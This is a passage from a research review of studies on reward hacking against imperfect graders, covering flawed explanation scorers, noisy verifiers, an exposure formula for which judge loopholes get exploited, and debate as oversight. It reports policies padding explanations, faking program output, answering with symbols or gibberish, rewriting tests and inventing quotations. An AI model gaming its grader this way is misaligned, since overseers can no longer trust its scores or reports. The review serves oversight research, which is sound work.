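| None | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Lazy | 2.71 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Negligent | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

The complete protection against some flaws follows directly from the code, as the researchers acknowledge, because a flaw in a step that the grader no longer performs can't change the reward. How well the policies learned to play is more informative. They took about 50 training steps to reach a true score of 2.7 under plain scoring, 200 under consultancy and 300 with critiques. The slower methods required fewer comparisons, however. A flawless grader made about 9 per clue under plain scoring, 4.5 under consultancy and 2.3 with critiques.

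Neither procedure addressed bias, because the grader still has to decide which of two words is closer to the clue, and the bias affects that decision. Both procedures reduced the damage, though the researchers think longer training might have increased the damage. They expect AI assistance to help people find things to judge, and they consider people's biases in the final judgment important to study further.

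Cheating was also unusually hard for the critic. A reader of *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* noted in a comment that the best possible critique names the same bad word that determines the true score, so a critique can't be both persuasive and misleading. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' debates weren't limited in this way and won by inventing quotations. An overseer of superhuman work would be worse off than the biased grader, which still compares words correctly unless one of the two affected words is involved.

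### An exact score for explanations

The true score in Codenames is a count. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) score something closer to reasoning. Their policy explains why a set of access-control rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as a request to send an email. Ten features describe each request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all.

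This makes it possible to compute which features decided the outcome. A set of features is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same however the other features change. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose the rules block all requests that contain credentials and go to a public domain, and only those, whatever the tool. The minimal sufficient reason for blocking a request is then that it contains credentials and goes to a public domain.

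The policy writes two to four sentences, and a program extracts the features they cite. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason's features that the explanation cites. The true score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites just the credentials and the destination scores 1. One that cites only the credentials has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. One that cites all ten features has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33.

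Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of flawed grader by changing one part of this calculation at a time. Before any training, they measured each grader's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half a mistake. For example, suppose a grader checks only whether the cited features are sufficient, and it compares the three explanations above. It correctly prefers the two-feature explanation to the one-feature explanation, scores the two-feature and ten-feature explanations equally (half a mistake), and wrongly prefers the ten-feature explanation to the one-feature explanation (one mistake). Its selection error on these three pairs is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5.

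They also recorded the average difference between each grader's score and the true score, which is positive for optimistic graders and negative for pessimistic ones.

| Grader | Selection error | Average difference | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: has no precision term | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
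| Outcome only: checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise: 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse: can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated: lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model: finds the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

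The policy was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. After supervised training, it scored 0.731 on 96 cases from rule sets it had not seen. It then trained against each grader for 150 steps, while the exact grader separately scored every answer. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

### Four outcomes of training

Under the two graders that ignored irrelevant features, the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In the first sufficiency run, the grader's score on the test cases reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In one late example, the policy explained a blocked email by citing eight features, only three of which mattered. The sufficiency grader gave this explanation 1.00, but the explanation's true score was 0.55.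 The explanations did not get longer, so a check on their length would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only grader stalled training. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same score and every advantage was zero. The policy received no training signal in 137 of 150 steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started.

Noise weakened the training signal but did not eliminate it. With 5% noise, the policy did nearly as well as with the exact grader. With 15% and 30%, it ended below its starting level. The effect of noise depended heavily on the training method. Under an earlier recipe that did not limit the size of updates, the run with 15% noise collapsed to a true score of 0.083, and even one run with the exact grader fell to 0.401.

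The remaining graders did little or no harm, because they ranked explanations almost correctly even when their scores were wrong. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a grader that scores every answer too low by the same amount doesn't change what the policy learns. The outdated grader's average score ended at 0.619 in one run and 0.458 in the other, but both policies matched those trained on the exact score. The coarse grader was less clearly harmless, because its second run scored 0.065 below the average of the exact runs, exceeding the 0.05 limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set.

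The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the language model grader, Claude Haiku, because its scores started too high (0.884 against a true 0.731). But its selection error was low, and training went well. This is weak evidence that language models are safe graders, because there was only one such run. Claude Haiku also only listed the features that an explanation mentioned, while a program that knew the rules did the rest of the grading.

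### Whether optimistic graders do more harm

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a signal

A run's damage is the average true score of the exact runs, 0.871, minus that run's true score. The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic graders appear to do 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. In the first sufficiency run, 55% of the steps carried a signal. The formula gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21 for that run, and the actual damage was 0.204.

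The formula fits most of the runs well, partly because the researchers chose it after seeing them. The sufficiency grader and the grader with 15% noise had similar selection errors (0.209 and 0.192) and did similar damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). The factor of 2.3 makes optimism look worse only because the sufficiency runs did their damage in fewer steps. Many of their groups got identical scores, so the policy learned nothing from them.

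The scores each grader gave would matter more to a developer. The sufficiency grader's training scores ended near 1, so those runs looked successful. The noisy grader's scores ended at 0.515 and 0.346, below the true scores. A developer would probably have investigated the noisy runs and released a policy from one of the padded runs.

### What the second set of runs confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, and varied the amount of supervised training and several technical settings. They registered most of their predictions before the runs.

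As before, the sufficiency grader lowered the true score. It did so in all ten new comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The policies padded their explanations each time. Among graders tested with the same settings, the recall-only grader lowered the true score the most, and the outdated and coarse graders barely lowered it. In these runs, optimism also mattered when selection error was equal. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012.

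The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 for the sufficiency grader in the first experiment but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the second. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several technical explanations, such as the precision of the model's weights, and none accounted for the difference. The ratio between optimistic and pessimistic graders was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so it confirms little more than the direction of the difference.

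The policy also had to be good enough to exploit the flaw. Under the sufficiency grader, Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 after little supervised training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.087 after more training.

A program can compute F1 without error, but F1 is only one definition of a good explanation, as a test on real access rules showed. The researchers asked the policies to explain 80 decisions from five public rule sets not used in training. The policy that had learned to pad cited nearly everything (recall 0.965). It got the highest F1 of the six models tested, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained one, though the intervals overlapped. Padding lowers precision less when more of the features matter.

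### Why random mistakes often do little harm

The damage from noise in the first experiment seems to conflict with the results of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and, for some groups of answers, reversed every test result. Without noise, the policy averaged 0.890 late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, it stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it lost 2 points. These estimates are imprecise, with an interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

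Simple algebra explains the tolerance. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage. If the grader accepts three of eight answers, their advantage of +1.29 becomes −1.29, and the others' −0.77 becomes +0.77. With a probability p of reversal, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

where A is the correct advantage. At p = 0.2, the policy still gets 60% of the correct push on average, in the right direction. At p = 0.5, the pushes cancel out.

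Reversing individual answers, which scrambles the ranking within a group, did more harm than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 without noise. Only two runs tested individual reversals.

The 15% noise in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment was also much heavier than it sounds. Their grader had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it misread at least one in 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% of explanations. A "15% error rate" therefore means very different things in the two studies.

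Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. The researchers ran each judge only once and don't claim to know how the policy raised its scores from the smaller one, but using that judge did far more damage than randomly reversing 30% of the groups. They say their noise tests don't cover persistent blind spots.

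### Mistakes that the policy can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors using an arithmetic checker with programmed flaws. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did systematic rejections of right answers, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. That checker rejected almost every right answer at first. Then the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo policy inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both policies then learned arithmetic.

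Systematic acceptance of wrong answers was worse, and how much worse depended on the flaw. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and mostly kept doing the arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write a Python program and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

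In another test, a checker that wrongly accepted fewer answers at first produced a less accurate policy, especially with OLMo. The looser checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, for example 90 to 110 when the right answer was 100. The stricter one accepted errors on one side only, for example 100 to 110. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A policy that can't yet calculate exactly has the best chance of getting its answers accepted if it aims for the middle of the range, which is 100 for the looser checker and 105 for the stricter one.

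For the milder flaws, using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to turn a permanent shortfall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two, and even then the policy usually kept producing the text that fooled the flawed checker.

### Are wrong acceptances or wrong rejections worse?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the direction of errors. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and reversed verdicts at random. They varied the false-positive rate x and the false-negative rate p from 0 to 0.5, with one run per setting, and concluded that false negatives do more damage. For the larger model, this equation fits the final accuracy:

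accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565x − 0.936x² + 0.577p − 1.052p² − 1.978xp + 0.0344 log₂ r

Here r is the number of answers per question, which was 8, 16 or 32. The fitted surface peaks at p = 0 and x = 0.3, about 7 to 9 percentage points above the value for a perfect grader. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn against taking this peak too literally.

The equation gives only weak support to their conclusion. With x = 0.5 and no false negatives, the predicted accuracy is 4.9 points above that of a perfect grader. With p = 0.5 and no false positives, it is 2.6 points above. False negatives are slightly worse, but each kind of error seems to help when it occurs alone, which suggests that the equation doesn't describe mild noise very well. The corresponding equation for the smaller model reverses the order, predicting a loss of 14 points from 50% false positives and 10 points from 50% false negatives.

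False positives were also the more harmful error in a study of code generation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts from theory that Youden's J determines how much random errors weaken the learning signal. Gupta and Joshi report that two graders with the same J of 0.3 gave different results in its experiments. The policy reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

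The policy's accuracy may explain these differences. False negatives can occur only on right answers, and false positives only on wrong ones. If a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right, a 30% false-negative rate produces 18 wrong verdicts and a 30% false-positive rate produces 12. If it gets 20 right, the numbers are 6 and 24. With a perfect grader and eight answers per question, the fitted equations give an accuracy of about 61% for the larger model and 40% for the smaller one. The code policy stayed near 20%. In each case, the more harmful error was the one that would affect more answers. Neither study tested this explanation.

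This is consistent with the finding that policies exploit optimistic graders. As with the earlier grader R, the policy can't make random false positives more frequent, so their effect depends mainly on how many verdicts they change. A negligent or sufficiency grader accepts a recognisable kind of wrong answer, which training can make more common. Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction from the wider literature. In their account, the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how much is lost in each case.

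### Graders with similar accuracy

Two graders can be similarly accurate but err in different directions and produce policies of different quality, so accuracy alone is not enough to rank them. In the Codenames runs without the incentive, the lazy grader judged about 49% of the final clues correctly and the negligent grader about 43%. But the lazy grader understated the score of a fairly good policy, while the negligent grader overstated the score of a worse one. With the incentive, the two policies' true scores were a full point apart.

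Selection error is a better measure than accuracy because GRPO learns from comparisons between answers. But selection error doesn't distinguish between a grader that misranks different answers from case to case and one that always favours padding. Arunkumar and colleagues needed two more measurements to predict the outcome of a training run: whether the grader's scores were too high or too low on average, and how often a short trial run produced groups of answers that all got the same score.

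The outcome-only grader comes closest to an overseer who can't judge the work. It had no information about the reasons and ranked the worse explanation higher almost half the time. Its policies usually got no signal about their reasons, and the quality of their explanations drifted. In the second experiment, one such run lost 0.019 and another lost 0.094, which was as much as under the sufficiency grader. The grader's own score stayed near 1 in both runs. A person who can't judge the work would probably also reward fluent, detailed explanations, and so would behave more like the sufficiency grader.

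## Predicting which of a grader's flaws a model will exploit

An experimenter who programs a flaw into a checker knows what the policy might exploit. But a language model used as a judge has many flaws that nobody chose, and a policy may exploit one of them, several or none. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to which of these will happen.

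They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems with known answers. A program first compared the policy's final answer with the reference answer. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, mostly because of how the answers were written. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters therefore rechecked every rejected answer. In a test on such answers, it accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning the judge on labelled examples raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

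The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but worse to train against. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply while the scores from GPT-4o, the reference grader, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. Nothing like this happened with the original judge. The policy's average score on six maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3 with the original judge, 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge and 55.0 with the program alone.

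Yet the original judge had plenty of flaws. When Huang and colleagues tested both judges with worthless answers, the original accepted 24% of those made up of symbols and 21% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned judge accepted 30% of the symbol answers but only 11% of the gibberish. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it can expect per training step:

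exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and the false-positive rate here covers only those answers.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 1% of them it writes only a symbol, and the judge accepts 90% of these. In another 4% it only asserts that it is right, and the judge accepts 40%. The judge then rewards the symbol about 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.3 times per step and the assertion about 256 × 0.04 × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 times. The policy should therefore exploit the assertion first, even though the judge is less than half as likely to accept it.

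Exposure also predicts when exploitation will begin. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, use of a pattern rose sharply after it had been rewarded 234 to 804 times, at roughly step 280 ÷ exposure. This formula gives about step 70 for the assertion and step 120 for the symbol.

### Planting the patterns

The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 14 patterns were all degenerate answers that contained no mathematics. They included lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness, opening phrases with no reasoning after them, and fake system messages. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues. The fourteenth came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which even GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time.

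The untrained policy almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of 174,760 samples matched any of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with worthless answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated among three groups of patterns:

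| Starting policy | Group A (5 patterns) | Group B (5 patterns) | Group C (4 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which every group gets every dose once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stays the same in all three rows while the propensity changes, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

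The experiment used seven judges, all of which saw the reference answer. Four judges each graded the three starting policies on hard problems and, in separate runs, on easy ones, for a total of 24 core runs. The original policy had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. The other three judges graded the same policies on hard problems only (9 runs), and three control runs used a policy with nothing planted. Each of these 36 main runs lasted 300 steps.

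The researchers recorded every exposure score before training. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

### Which pattern the policy exploited first

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. The AUC in this table is the chance that an exploited pattern had a higher score than an unexploited one in the core runs:

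| Score measured before training | First exploited pattern ranked top | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

Accuracy has an AUC below 0.5, so exploitation was somewhat more common under the more accurate judges. The comparison puts accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because accuracy gives all 14 patterns in a run the same score. The false-positive rate has a high AUC partly because there were many patterns that the judges almost never accepted, and any sensible score would rank those low. Among the patterns that a judge does accept, exposure is much better at identifying the winner. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

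The seven judges included both judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. Each graded the same starting policies, so only the acceptance rates differed. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a bare opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one exploited the original, and it was the only one that gave the original judge an exposure above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which a policy exploited any pattern in the main runs.

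This explains much of the puzzle. Huang and colleagues had averaged over many versions of each pattern, but a policy repeats whichever version earns a reward. A judge's false-positive rate for one version could differ from the average for that pattern by as much as 67 percentage points. Still, nobody measured how often Huang and colleagues' policy produced these answers at the start. Fine-tuning also may not account for the whole difference, because the fine-tuned judge was given the question, while the original was given only the two answers to compare.

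### Making the predictors disagree

In the main runs, planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and 14 patterns competed at once. Lyu and colleagues followed up with six runs in which they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure would disagree with either the false-positive rate or propensity. These are the figures for one of the two runs with each pair:

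| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of special authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 (82) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Unsupported claim of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 (62) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Opening phrase only | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
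| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Unsupported claim of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 (84) |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | False system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

In all six runs, the model exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Exploitation began within the predicted window, but always earlier than the best estimate. The exploited pattern's exposure was always more than twice the other's, and the researchers had dropped another pair before training because its exposures were too similar to give a clear prediction.

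In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win after the block in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that had won originally. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, because the policy moved on to another pattern. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which didn't change the winner.

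### Why hard questions invite exploitation

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. It did so in 7 of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, even though the judges accepted worthless answers equally often on easy and hard problems. Some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4 on easy problems, but the policy did not exploit them there.

This happens because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. As with grader S, a worthless answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 if it is the only one of eight accepted. If the judge also accepts five right answers, the advantage drops to +0.58. On average, an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

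A pattern also has to do better than the policy's other answers. If q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, a pattern's average advantage is roughly

(false-positive rate − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. If a judge accepts an assertion 40% of the time, the assertion's average normalized advantage is therefore about +0.47 on hard problems and −0.50 on easy ones, where training discourages it. A symbol accepted 90% of the time gets +1.69 on hard problems and +0.54 on easy ones.

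Multiplying these values by propensity gives a refined score, with an AUC of 0.993. The two patterns in the earlier example are much closer on this score than their exposure suggests. On hard problems, the assertion scores 0.04 × 0.47 ≈ 0.019 and the symbol 0.01 × 1.69 ≈ 0.017. The refined score also helps to explain the failed prediction in the blocking experiment. The pattern predicted to win had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers, so using the pattern offered almost no advantage.

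Dividing by the standard deviation contributes modestly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised this step for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a question with success rate p gets a weight of 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which is 2.5 at a rate of 20% and 2.1 at 65%, a difference of about a fifth. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, an accepted exploit would still get about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easier ones.

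Changing the algorithm may not help. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on images and text, and found that GRPO was the most resistant of three algorithms to reward hacking at the smaller model size. RLOO, which also compares answers within a group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards, was much less resistant.

The danger should be greatest on questions the policy can't solve at all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a policy normally learns nothing from such questions, so if a judge accepts a worthless answer to one, training can reinforce only that answer.

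The relevant difficulty is difficulty for the policy. A superhuman policy might find a problem easy even when no overseer could follow its work, and it could then earn reward through right answers as well as exploits. But developers usually want to train a model on problems near the limit of its ability, where right answers are rare. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

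### After the first exploit

Exposure doesn't predict how a run ends. In six runs, the policy exploited another pattern after the first, and each time the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the pattern with lower exposure had replaced the one with higher exposure by step 300.

The formula for the average advantage explains why. At the start, a pattern only has to be accepted more often than the policy's ordinary answers. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, q rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and another pattern can gain only if it has a higher rate and still appears in the policy's answers. In one run, a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate had vanished from the outputs, so an exploit with a 61% rate stayed dominant.

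The results depend heavily on the planted answers. Without them, no policy exploited its judge within 300 steps. A longer experiment might have found exploitation even without them, since Huang and colleagues planted nothing and their policy began exploiting the fine-tuned judge only after about 450 steps. The planted answers may also differ from the habits a model picks up in ordinary training.

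The judges also had an easy job, since they only had to notice that a symbol or a boast didn't match the reference answer. Xverify-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters that gives its verdict directly, almost never made the mistake, accepting each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. These errors are therefore very different from an inability to assess the work. They also exclude the fluent wrong solutions that fooled the judges in Wang's and Zhou's experiments, because the detectors treated any answer with real mathematical work as an ordinary attempt.

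### One judge, mild or severe

The control runs are the clearest evidence that a judge's weakness depends partly on the policy. All three used Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, the most easily fooled judge, and the policies didn't exploit it, but the policies in the three matching runs with planted patterns all did. A researcher who had run only the controls might have concluded that a very poor judge is safe to train against.

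In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found similar variation among ordinary models. They asked models to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each model submitted two files, one with the problem and its solution and the other with the test, and could cheat by editing either. Of eight models trained with this flawed check, only two learned to cheat.

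Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats. In the training that followed, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B learned to cheat in most of their answers, two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated. Qwen2.5 7B cheated by rewriting the test, while Qwen2.5 3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

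A model's tendency to exploit flaws is separate from its skill at exploiting them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some ways of cheating at programming tasks and tested them on others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

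Two policies can be equally capable, and so equally far ahead of the same judge, but differ in how often they try what the judge wrongly accepts. Neither the gap account nor the judge account of hacking covers this difference. Such habits may also explain why the policies in the CHERRL testbed took so much longer to exploit a bonus for self-praise than one for polite closings, since a chat model probably ends its answers politely far more often than it praises them.

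How weak a judge is therefore depends partly on the policy trained against it. A researcher who measures accuracy, or even selection error, on answers that the policy seldom writes can miss that weakness. Sampling the policy first takes little compute, since Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. Training several policies with different habits against each judge would also show how much a result depends on the policy.

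### Whether a stronger policy would keep to its habits

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could only find a flaw by accident and then repeat it. Some evidence suggests that larger models also begin this way. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and read its reasoning as it learned. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of successful exploits didn't mention exploiting anything, compared with 16.7% at a later one, so the early exploits looked accidental. The experiment used fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning, however, so the order may differ in real training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that capable models can settle into a rewarding strategy before they discover the intended one, so their starting habits also matter a great deal.

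Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only amplifies abilities a model already has or can also combine simple skills into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes both views and supports the second. If the second view is right, a policy might build an exploit that it never produced before training.

Theory gives a further reason to doubt predictions based on exposure, which treats each pattern separately and leaves out spillovers between them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives when the share of wrong answers among accepted ones will grow. One term in its condition increases with that share, so exploitation tends to reinforce itself once it has begun, which fits the importance of starting propensity. Another term, called leakage, can favour wrong answers even while they are rare. It is positive when the changes that favour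 right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. Learning a confident style might have this effect.

A policy can also learn about its grader during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with tests that it could cheat in three ways. At intervals, they asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and why. By their measure, the model could judge correctness from about step 27, predict test results from step 47 and explain how to exploit the tests from step 103. It began cheating frequently only around step 164.

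When Beigi and colleagues later blocked two of the three ways to cheat, the model switched to the one that remained. Training with the complete tests cut cheating from 40% of solutions to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits. When the flawed tests returned, it resumed frequent cheating after 22 steps. Exposure can partly explain this speed, because the 3% rate is about as high as the propensities that Lyu and colleagues had planted. But that rate arose during training, so nobody could have measured it in the starting policy.

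A still stronger policy might change its behaviour as soon as it learns what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style, while an authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Later versions followed the graders' preference more than earlier ones did. In a separate example, a late version that was asked for a random odd number answered 4 after seeing a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers.

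Such a model's propensity to produce a pattern can change with what it knows about the grader. A pattern it almost never produces could appear in most of its answers once it has worked out, or been told, that the grader accepts it. But reasoning about a grader doesn't always lead to exploitation. OpenAI found that during part of o3's training, the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, while successful reward hacking remained very rare.

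A developer could allow for this by measuring propensity twice, once under normal conditions and once after telling the policy what its grader accepts. EleutherAI's Qwen model would have looked safe only in the first test.

Both measurements still require a list of flaws and a way to recognise wrong answers. The list is easy to make when the wrong answers are symbols and boasts, but it can't be made from the training record when the errors are subtler. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with only the prompts, answers and grader's verdicts can't tell whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all right. Someone therefore has to check at least some of the answers independently.

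## Whether weak AI judges err as non-expert people do

People usually do the independent checking, and a small or weakened model can replace them in an experiment only if it makes roughly the same mistakes a non-expert would. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having people and models judge the same kind of debates.

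The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. For example, one true statement about supersonic aircraft is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement paired with it is that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Neither copy had access to text hidden from the judge.

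Each judge first accepted or rejected a general claim about the topic, for example, that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The judge then picked one of the two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and picked again. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. They analysed 507 judgments by people recruited online and more than 75,000 by models.

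Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, when the consultant was assigned a side to argue, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet people's average confidence rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

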